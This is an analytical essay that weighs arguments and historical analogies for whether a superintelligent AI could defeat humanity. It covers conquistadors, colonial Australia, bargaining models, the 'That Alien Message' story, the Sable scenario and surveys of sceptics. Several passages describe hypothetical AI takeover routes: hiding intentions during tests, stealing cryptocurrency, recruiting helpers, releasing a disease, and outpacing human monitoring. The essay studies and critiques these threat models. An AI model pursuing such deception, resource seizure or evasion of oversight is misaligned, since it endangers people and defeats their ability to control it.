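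Yudkowsky explains that the law didn't save the horses because it assumes both parties go on existing. When cars arrived, many horses could still pull a cart, but their work was worth less than the hay they ate, and owners sent them to the glue factory. By the same logic, a superintelligence would gain from keeping people only if their work was worth more to it than whatever else it could do with the land, energy and sunlight that keep them alive. He thinks it would be odd if that were true.

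Thompson (2025) offers a more hopeful economic model, in which even a greedy superintelligence stops short of taking everything "under surprisingly weak conditions". If there are several superintelligences, people can move to the one that treats them best. If there is only one, it benefits when people produce more, as a dictator benefits from having a prosperous country to tax. If it has no long-term interest in people, they can still withhold future work unless it pays them. But all three cases depend on human work being worth something to the AI, which the horse example puts in doubt. Even if the model holds, humanity may end up well fed but ruled by an autocrat.

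#### Bargaining without being useful

People might get a deal even if they had nothing to trade, because the winner of a fight also loses something. Suppose an AI is certain to win, but the fight would destroy 5% of what it wants. It should then prefer any peaceful settlement that gives it more than 95%. A bargain is therefore possible even when one side is far stronger, but the weaker side's share shrinks to roughly what the stronger side saves by not fighting. That share is almost nothing if the AI can win with almost no losses.

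When the gap between AI and people is smaller, the two sides have more to divide, but they are also more likely to disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 90%, people put it at 30%, and each side expects to lose a tenth of the total by fighting. The AI will accept no less than 80% and people will offer at most 40%, so they fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model to AI of broadly human ability and argues that such failures are especially likely because people find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or see how it reasons. He also expects both sides to have trouble committing to a deal. For instance, an AI that grows stronger every year has a reason to break this year's agreement next year.

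Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports an argument for offering deals to AIs. The law professor Peter Salib points out that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. An AI strong enough to attempt a takeover but unsure of success might accept a deal if it were offered one. This seems plausible for such an AI, but much less plausible for the superintelligence in the gorilla comparison, which would have little reason to doubt that it would win.

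### How large a gap, and how fast

The relationship between humans and gorillas is good evidence that a gap in ability can decide who controls the future, even when the winners bear the losers no ill will. It is much less useful for judging how large the gap has to be. Humans and gorillas differ by about 2% in their genes and threefold in brain size, and only humans have developed science. Nobody knows how to convert any of these differences into a gap between a person and a machine.

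The speed is just as uncertain, because it depends on when you start counting. Humans took ten million years to reach their present position counting from the split from gorillas, 200,000 years counting from the first *Homo sapiens*, and 12,000 counting from the start of farming. An AI that made equivalent progress a million times as fast would need ten years by the first count, about ten weeks by the second, and four days by the third.

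## Comparisons with conquerors, earlier centuries and aliens

Humans and gorillas differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of human dominance over gorillas came from intelligence. When one human society conquers another, both sides have the same kind of brain, so the winner's advantage must come from something else, such as weapons, organisation, experience or resistance to disease. Conquests are therefore weak evidence of what greater intelligence brings, but better evidence of how a small force can beat a large one.

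Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs more narrowly, to illustrate an attack with unfamiliar technology. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book, Quirk quotes their guess that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", which they compare to the guns the Aztecs faced. According to another review, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, they describe the gun as an Aztec warrior might have understood it: "a stick where they point it at you and you die".

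This is shaky history, because guns played only a small part in the conquests. Hernán Cortés landed with a few cannons and had little gunpowder. The Aztecs also learned to avoid cannon fire, which didn't require knowing how a cannon works. A sixteenth-century account compiled from native witnesses describes warriors running in zigzags and throwing themselves flat when they saw a cannon about to fire. Surprise mattered most when there was no time to learn, as when Francisco Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor at their first meeting, killed his attendants with a volley of gunfire and took him hostage.

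### How a few hundred men won

The fullest attempt to draw lessons about AI from these events is a 2020 study by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He argued that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

| Commander | European troops | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 when he landed in 1519, with 13 horses | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
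| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | Seized the emperor at once, but Spain did not control the whole region until 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Rich states around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | Captured a string of important ports for Portugal, starting in 1507 |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only slightly better technology and very little knowledge of the region. It can do so even while fighting its own side. Cortés, whose expedition was illegal, had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru.

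Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian. He had picked Cortés and Pizarro and guessed that there would be a third case from the same period before he found Afonso. This is some protection against cherry-picking, but he was looking for another success. The same period also has failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the army sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Afonso's success was also less complete than Kokotajlo suggests. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so his rivals could still trade through the Red Sea.

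The size of the Spaniards' technological advantage is also debatable. Kokotajlo calls both sides "medieval, feudal civilizations", but one military historian puts Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe and Asia. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel and had never faced cavalry, which European infantry had taken centuries to learn to stop. If the gap was that large, the conquests are weaker evidence of what a slightly superior AI could do.

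Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the conquest of Mexico. He thinks that 500 local warriors, given all of Cortés's weapons and trained well, would probably not have succeeded. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. No AI will have that kind of practice at taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience. That may be true, but the conquistadors can't be evidence for it.

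### Smallpox and allies

The usual objection is that the conquerors won because of disease. A reader of Kokotajlo's study cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which gives Old World diseases a large part in the European conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox swept through Tenochtitlan only after the emperor was dead and the Spaniards had fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. Charles Mann's *1493* gives smallpox a bigger role in the city's fall, but Kokotajlo thought this exaggerated, since Cortés still had to fight his way in against an enormous army. In Peru, a plague and a civil war had weakened the empire before Pizarro arrived, but disease did not help Afonso. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading some history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

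He is probably right about the first battles, but disease seems to have mattered much more afterwards. By many estimates, Mexico lost up to 90% of its people over the following century, which left few to resist Spanish rule. In Asia, where no such collapse happened, the Portuguese held ports but never ruled the great empires inland. Only the two conquests that came with mass death led to lasting control of a whole population. An advocate who cites those two as precedents for an AI takeover is therefore partly citing the disease pathway again.

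Allies change the story even more. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. At most one in 80 of his soldiers was Spanish, and his army may have been the larger one. It would be about as accurate to say that the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects overthrew them with Spanish help. Much of the familiar version comes from the Spaniards' own letters and memoirs. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that these recast the conquest as a just war. People writing for that purpose had little reason to play down their own part.

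The Spaniards' allies badly weaken the comparison as evidence that better weapons beat greater numbers, but strengthen it as evidence that a small newcomer can end up in charge, because an AI could recruit people too. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. Similarly, the Spaniards broke their treaties after the war and ruled over their former allies.

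The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had their best chance to avoid this in the summer of 1520, when he took shelter in their city after losing much of his army escaping from Tenochtitlan. They could probably have defeated him, but they hated the Aztecs and thought he would be useful. A government that found a dangerous AI in its own data centres might face the same choice. It could switch the AI off, but it might keep it running if it was losing a war or feared that a rival's AI was further ahead.

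### Colonial Australia

The British took Australia without any event as decisive as the siege in which the Aztecs lost their capital. In 1788 a fleet landed fewer than 1,500 people, most of them convicts and their guards, on a continent where at least 300,000 Aboriginal people lived in small, scattered communities. Over the next century settlers took the land for farms and sheep, killed people who resisted, and brought diseases. By 1900 perhaps 100,000 Aboriginal people were left. The law treated the continent as having belonged to nobody, an idea Australia's highest court didn't reject until 1992.

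The colonization of Australia is closer to the indifferent AI that Yudkowsky describes. Many settlers wanted pasture more than they wanted anyone dead, and they ignored Aboriginal law and custom in their plans. No single moment showed everyone that the contest had begun. If AI caused harm this way, people would keep losing land, water and electricity to projects that had nothing to do with them, and they would notice the pattern late.

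The comparison with the colonisation of Australia fails on numbers and organisation. Aboriginal communities had no common government or army, and few ways to warn one another across a continent. Humanity has billions of people, satellites, and states that already watch for threats. The settlers could also feed themselves and raise children without Aboriginal help, whereas an AI would at first depend on people for power and repairs.

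Australia is also an example of permanent loss of control without extinction. More than 800,000 people identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. They have won back rights over some of the land because some of the conquerors' descendants came to think the conquest was wrong. Whether an AI could come to a similar view about its own actions is a question about alignment.

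### The eleventh century against the twenty-first

In TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity's position against a superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". The technological gap is so large that the medieval side would clearly lose, since it couldn't reach modern aircraft or see the artillery firing at it.

But much of the modern side's advantage in that war would come from its size. About 300 million people were alive in the 11th century, so the modern world would outnumber them by more than 25 to one. It would also bring its factories, oil and ships. A single modern engineer sent back to the year 1050 would be far less of a threat. Even if she knew exactly how a tank works, she would need good steel, rubber, refined fuel and thousands of trained workers to build one. A new superintelligence would be somewhere between the engineer and the invading modern world,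 because it would own no factories but would be in a world full of them.

The comparison better conveys how badly the losers would have predicted their defeat. A medieval king's advisers, asked to list the military inventions that might defeat them, could have suggested larger catapults, better armour or a new kind of fire, but not radar, nerve gas or the atomic bomb, because they lacked the ideas needed to invent them.

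Yudkowsky made a stronger version of this point after a talk at the TED conference in 2023. He asked his audience to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Even if the design were detailed enough for people to build it, he said, they would be surprised when cold air came out. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and releases that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes colder than the room. Nobody in the 11th century knew that temperature and pressure are related in this way. Quirk mentions a similar example in the book, about teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator.

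The medieval builders would have the complete plans and make every part themselves, but they would not know what the machine was for until they switched it on and felt the cold air. Inspecting an AI's designs before building them might likewise fail to keep people safe, because inspectors might understand each component and miss what the whole device does. Testing would catch many surprises, but not a device that behaved harmlessly in the laboratory and did something else once there were a million of them.

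#### How much surprise known physics leaves

One objection is that we know far more physics than people did in the 11th century, who didn't know the laws that make an air conditioner work. Physicists today have tested their theories of ordinary matter so thoroughly that they are very unlikely to have missed a force that could boil a city. They also know that energy has to come from somewhere, that machines give off heat, and that no signal travels faster than light.

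These limits still leave plenty of room for invention. Physicists had the main ideas of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, yet nobody built a transistor until 1947 or a laser until 1960. When his host at TED asked for examples, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might find surprises in the human brain, because nobody fully understands how it works. This is a sensible example, since nobody can use the known laws governing a brain's atoms to work out what will change a person's mind.

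The limits also help defenders a little, because anything built on a large scale uses energy and gives off heat. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in their story. As I'd Rather Be Writing retells it, the AI's fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people and the oceans boil away as coolant. People could detect that heat without any new physics, but by then it would be too late to help them.

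Nobody can offer direct evidence for a weapon that nobody can foresee. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair on this point. The air conditioner analogy shows that one side can be completely surprised, but we would need evidence from real wars to know how often such surprises decide a conflict.

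#### When the weaker side won

A technological lead of a few decades is sometimes enough to win a war. In 1991 an American-led coalition with stealth aircraft and precision bombs defeated Iraq's large army, which had older equipment, in a 100-hour ground campaign. But technology helps much more with winning battles than with controlling a population. American forces with even better equipment spent twenty years in Afghanistan, and the Taliban were back in power when they left in 2021.

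Weaker societies that won usually did so either by narrowing the gap in weapons and skills or by fighting until the stronger side no longer thought the war was worth it. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from Europeans before it crushed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In Chile, the Mapuche faced the same kind of Spanish soldiers who had beaten the Incas. Their leader Lautaro learned how cavalry fought while working as a groom for the Spanish governor, and his forces killed the governor in 1553. The Mapuche became skilled horsemen and stayed independent until the 1880s. North Vietnam won in both ways, since it had Soviet and Chinese weapons and the United States could give up the war and go home.

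American forces could withdraw from Vietnam and Afghanistan, but a hostile AI might have no home to return to. Public opinion also limited what those forces could do, whereas the AI might not care how many people it killed. Wearing the AI down would work best while it still needed people to keep its power stations running, since workers could then go on strike or sabotage the stations.

Catching up takes time, and a weaker side can do it too late. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and raised a rebellion against them. According to Kokotajlo, he wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake his capital before his followers lost heart. Japan had about fifty years to catch up, from the 1850s, when American warships forced it to open its ports, to 1905, when it defeated Russia. People facing an AI might have only weeks, although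 they could narrow the gap much faster if they had capable AI that stayed loyal to them.

### A civilisation that thinks a million times as fast

In TIME, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a superintelligence as a whole alien civilisation inside computers, thinking at millions of times human speed and surrounded by creatures that seem to it very stupid and very slow. He offered this image in place of a bookish program that sends nasty emails. It includes a difference in speed that the comparison with the Aztecs and the Spaniards lacks, since both peoples thought at the same speed.

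The conversion is simple. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as a person, then in *d* days it gets through

$$\text{years of thought} = \frac{s \times d}{365}$$

| Speed, compared with a person | Thinking done in an hour | Thinking done in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 days | 100 days |
| 10,000 times | 14 months | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 114 years | 2,700 years |

At a million times human speed, a ten-minute phone call between two ministers would give the AI 19 years to think about what they might decide. Even at 100 times, a committee that took a week to reply would give it nearly two years. Speed is the strongest part of the comparison because human institutions depend on people meeting, reading and taking time to decide, and a much faster opponent could have prepared for every likely decision before they made it.

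"Millions of times" is a guess, however. It usually comes from comparing nerve cells, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with computer chips, which go through billions of cycles a second. But a single thought may take an AI a vast number of calculations, so the ratio doesn't translate directly into speed of thinking. Amodei's forecast for about 2027 was 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, an AI would do between ten days and three months of human thinking in a day.

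#### What the aliens didn't notice

Yudkowsky had already reversed the roles in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, in which humans are the fast thinkers. (Arthur Frost adapted it for an animated video in 2024.) In a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. After about seven weeks the pattern has carried 4,194,304 bits, roughly as much data as a small photograph, and it then stops for ten years.

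Almost everyone clever on Earth works on the pattern. They eventually realise that it is a frame of video from a five-dimensional universe, and that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer there. The aliens who own the computer are trying to teach them the word for "rock". The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and study alien physics papers. They break into alien computers and send designs to alien laboratories. They pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post, and the vials produce tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

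Those figures make the humans about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. The story is consistent on this point, since one frame every ten years for the humans would be about 190 frames a second for the aliens, a believable rate for a camera. But the gap is far larger than the one in TIME. At only a million times human speed, half a billion years of thinking would take 500 years of real time.

Yudkowsky's point is about evidence as much as speed. He thinks people learn far less from what they see than they could. In the story's best-known passage, he claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He grants that one bit of information can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. But 20 bits can pick out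 one possibility from a million, and a webcam delivers millions of bits a second.

titotal challenged the claim about the apple in 2023. He argues that Newton's theory of gravity takes far fewer symbols to write down, so a mind that preferred simple explanations would choose it. The evidence couldn't correct the choice either. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, so for an apple that falls a metre the difference is about a nanometre. If each pixel of the video covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have the theory on its list, which is possible. To find out that it was true, the AI would need better instruments.

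His own story makes the same point. After ten years of study, the best minds on Earth still have two rival theories of what the pattern means, and they can't tell which one is right until the stars start flickering again. The first 128 bits then settle the matter in about two minutes.

Thinking faster doesn't provide observations or make the post arrive sooner. The humans in the story need the aliens' published experiments, their laboratories and an alien to mix the vials. A real AI would have one large advantage over them, because it would already have read much of what people have written and wouldn't need a million years to work out who it was dealing with. It would still have to wait for each delivery, and for the thing it ordered to work. In the story, the humans go from the first vials to real power within days only because tiny self-building machines do everything after the vials are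 mixed, and nobody knows whether such machines are possible.

The aliens also never check what their simulated people are doing. Yudkowsky writes that they "never suspected a thing" during the three days they ran whole generations of them. AI companies, by contrast, record much of what their models write and do, and some use automatic monitors that work at the models' own speed. An AI that did thousands of years of plotting in a day would leave thousands of years of records. No person could read more than a small fraction of them, so another AI would have to do the search.

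## Why sceptics remain unconvinced

People who hear that a superintelligence would defeat humanity often ask how exactly it would kill them. The question is reasonable but hard to answer well. If the answer is detailed, listeners can object, perhaps correctly, that the laboratory would have checked the order or that the bank would have frozen the account. A general answer, such as "it would find a way", is harder to dispute but sounds like magic.

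In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who worry about AI to sum up the best arguments of people who don't. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), includes two relevant replies. One mentioned the lack of a "very concrete story for everybody dying". Another said that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". To answer both objections, an advocate would have to tell a concrete story without basing a forecast on it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares tried to do with Sable.

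### Sable's twists

In their story, Sable's developer runs it for 16 hours on hard mathematics problems. During the test, Sable works out how to hide its intentions in the company's public chatbot. Copies of the chatbot then steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit helpers, including people who think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable releases a disease that resembles a mild cold but a month later gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and put AI to work throughout the economy, until Sable no longer needs humans.

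Scott Alexander complains in his Astral Codex Ten review that each twist in the Sable story gives readers another chance to say "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". He particularly dislikes an invented technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips. Without that technique, Sable could hardly go from safe to dangerous before anyone noticed. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which companies gradually hand the economy to AI because doing so is profitable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005, who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet.

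Alexander's reaction shows that someone can fear AI and still not believe the book's Sable scenario. He is comparing the book with his own work, but he recommends it to ordinary readers and thinks there is a real chance, though below 25%, that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Readers are right to doubt any story this detailed, since a plan with many steps can easily fail at one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, because they offer the Sable story only as an example. Readers can learn from such a story that a route exists, but not how likely an AI is to succeed by at least one route.

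### Marbles and causes of death

Experiments on how people judge probabilities give advocates some support. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet was an even chance of drawing a red marble. Another was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred this to the even chance, although the probability of winning it is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A third bet was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the even chance, although the third bet has a 52% probability of winning.

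In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained people's errors in the marble bets as a failure to adjust. People start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't move far enough from it. They thought people would underestimate the risk of a breakdown in a nuclear reactor or a human body for the same reason, because the failure of any one of many parts can cause it. Someone who thinks each pathway to an AI disaster is unlikely may similarly underestimate the total risk. However, the marble bets show only the direction of the error, because their chances of winning differed by just two percentage points.

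In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the invasion was an extra condition. If people overrate long chains of events in this way, they should find the story of Sable too believable, yet sceptics doubt it. The likely explanation is that an invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, whereas the twelve kinds of cancer in the Sable story give readers one more thing to doubt.

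People also give too little weight to causes that aren't named. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Others got a version with several major causes removed. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, but it less than doubled. The claim that a superintelligence "would find some way we haven't thought of" is a similar catch-all, so listeners may well underrate its likelihood.

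#### The opposite mistake

Listing the ways something can happen can also make people overrate it. Tversky and Derek Koehler described this in 1994 in a paper on *support theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

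$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Breaking an event into named parts usually brings more evidence to mind, so people judge the event more likely. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that an American's death was due to natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart disease and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

The estimates for the parts added up to about 1.26 times the estimate for the whole. If listing five pathways to disaster inflated each estimate by the same factor, a pathway that a reader put at 20% should be at about 16%. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster would then fall from 67% to 58%. The correction is fairly small here, but it would grow if an advocate split the pathways more finely.

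Listing the ways an AI might fail as well is a sensible precaution and adds to the support for *B*, but sceptics can overdo this too. One commenter on *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons not to worry, said that it contained about 50 of them, and that if each had only a 1% chance of being right, there would be a 39.5% chance that at least one was. The arithmetic is correct if the reasons are independent, but they are no more likely to be independent than the pathways are.

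Someone who has never thought about the pathways may underestimate the total risk, while someone who has just read an advocate's list of them may overestimate it. Pointing out either bias therefore doesn't settle who is right.

### Two months of argument

Another possible explanation is that the two sides have never properly listened to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Half were sceptics, including nine *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The other half were experts worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the worried participants.

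The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and proposed events that could happen by 2030 and might change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
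|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

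Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each side could state the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them. One worried participant summed up the sceptics' argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and her own side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Patel and Yudkowsky have the same disagreement about which outcome requires every one of a series of conditions to hold.

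The definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse that for a million years kept the population below a million or the economy tiny. An AI that took permanent control but left billions of people alive wouldn't count. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But the groups also disagreed widely about the chance that AI would kill most people, so the definition can't explain the whole gap.

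The groups also largely agree that AI will surpass people at mental work. The sceptics thought it almost certainly would by 2100, but their median date for AI becoming the main force in the world was 2450. Their reasons resemble the doubts about whether intelligence brings power. They expected some important tasks to still need people, robots to lag behind software, and customers to adopt new technology slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group.

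Neither side expected the next few years to resolve much of their disagreement. One of the best questions they found for narrowing it was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

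Sceptics remain unconvinced partly for a mathematical reason. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. A confident sceptic must therefore expect most future evidence to change their estimate very little.

The groups also trusted different people. The worried participants said they would become much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference. Hearing from more of the experts who are warning about the risk won't persuade someone who doesn't trust them.

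The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how a typical sceptic would respond. It also predates most of the evidence on AI cyberattacks and persuasion. But a lack of time or effort is unlikely to explain the result.

### What moves newcomers

People who haven't yet formed a view are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard Soares speak at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for 35, partly by raising counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies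 went ahead largely unimpeded.

| How much people had already heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median exaggerates the change because it moved from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. The drop among experts comes from two people, which is too few to mean much.

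The survey has other limits. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, nobody surveyed a comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker was one of the two authors. People gave their second answers immediately after the talk, but in the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the effect had gone when researchers checked five to ten months later. Since the question covered the whole case for alarm, the answers don't show whether anyone had changed their mind about who would win a conflict.

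Unsurprisingly, people are moved when they first hear the argument, whether or not it is sound. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on wording, even used articles about severe dangers from AI to test whether one reading session could detectably shift opinion.

People's picture of AI can also change without any argument about danger. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people who saw language models presented as companions credited them with more mental abilities, such as having intentions, than people who saw them presented as machines or tools. This matters because a reader who thinks of AI as a kind of calculator will struggle to imagine it as an opponent. But the experiment didn't include questions about catastrophes, and believing that a chatbot has intentions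 is very different from believing that it could defeat humanity.

Specialists may remain unconvinced partly because many have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

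This fits the Harvard result, but scepticism could instead be the reason people have read little about the risk, since people seldom read much about dangers they consider far-fetched. The sceptical superforecasters had read the arguments and could explain them, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

### Five kinds of sceptic

Sceptics disagree with different parts of the case, so no single argument could answer all of them. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts the sceptics into five groups and gives each group an invented name.

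| Group | What its members believe | Would more pathways persuade them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzlers | Nobody will build a superintelligence, or not for a very long time | No |
| How-skeptics | It couldn't take over or destroy the world | Possibly |
| Why-skeptics | It wouldn't want to | No |
| Solvabilists | People will solve the problem in time | No |
| Anthropociders | It would be good if AI replaced us | No |

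Only the second group disputes the conclusion of the multiple pathways argument. The taxonomy cites a British poll in which, among people who put the risk from AI below 1%, 34% said that AI couldn't defeat humanity, 35% said it wouldn't want to, and 61% expected something else to destroy civilisation first. These add up to more than 100%, so some people gave more than one reason. Winning the argument about pathways would therefore remove only one of these reasons for doubt.

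Advocates have trouble writing one version of the argument for everybody. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked where he could find a standard statement of it, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people come to expect disaster by changing their estimates in response to many observations, rather than through a neat deduction, and that different observations matter most to different people.

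He offered a five-step version anyway. It concerns AI that can reason about science at a human level:

1. Such an AI will want to kill everyone if it can, unless it values human survival for its own sake.
2. It won't value human survival unless researchers make a breakthrough in alignment.
3. Developers will soon make it capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If no breakthrough in alignment or international coordination comes first, disaster is therefore very likely.
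5. No such breakthrough is likely to come first.

The claim that AI would win is only part of the third premise. Chalmers asked for the standard cases for the premises, especially the first, second and fifth, so evidence about plagues or computer networks wouldn't have given him what he most wanted.

Bensinger's explanation is fair, since many sensible beliefs rest on a lot of small pieces of evidence. A doctor may be confident in a diagnosis that no single symptom proves. But such a case is hard to criticise, because if a sceptic refutes one observation, the advocate can say it was never the important one. Bensinger had said that the core of the worry fits into a tweet, yet he needed three further claims just to support the first premise. Readers who have seen only the short version may reasonably think advocates have left out the difficult parts.

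### Arguing by analogy

Advocates often use comparisons because they lack a simple proof, but these don't work even for some people who want to understand the danger. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* compares logical arguments about superintelligence to a dangerous gas with no smell, because they give no sense of alarm. The writer finds Yudkowsky's chess comparison too narrow because a chess engine does only one thing, and stretching it to cover every human activity seems so exaggerated that people laugh. The writer had also watched the animated version of *That Alien Message*, but had forgotten about it until someone recommended the story.

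People have also long disputed whether such comparisons are evidence at all. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how suddenly AI would surpass people. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, each of which had made the human economy grow far faster. He thought that if AI followed the pattern, the world economy might double every few weeks, with the growth spread across many firms and places.

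Yudkowsky answered that past cases are a good guide to a new one only when the same kind of process produces them all. For example, a student who wants to know when she will finish her thesis should ask how long other students took. But he thought AI had too little in common with the invention of farming to be predicted from it. Hanson replied that anyone thinking about something new has to ignore some details, and that it is safer to use ideas that have already worked on familiar cases.

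Yudkowsky and Hanson each had a point. A comparison supports a prediction only if the cause of the old result is also present in the new case. To show that, an advocate has to explain the cause, and the prediction then rests mostly on that explanation. But Hanson was right that such explanations need testing somewhere, and nobody can yet test one on a superintelligence. Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky himself used comparisons in TIME to tell the public what would happen.

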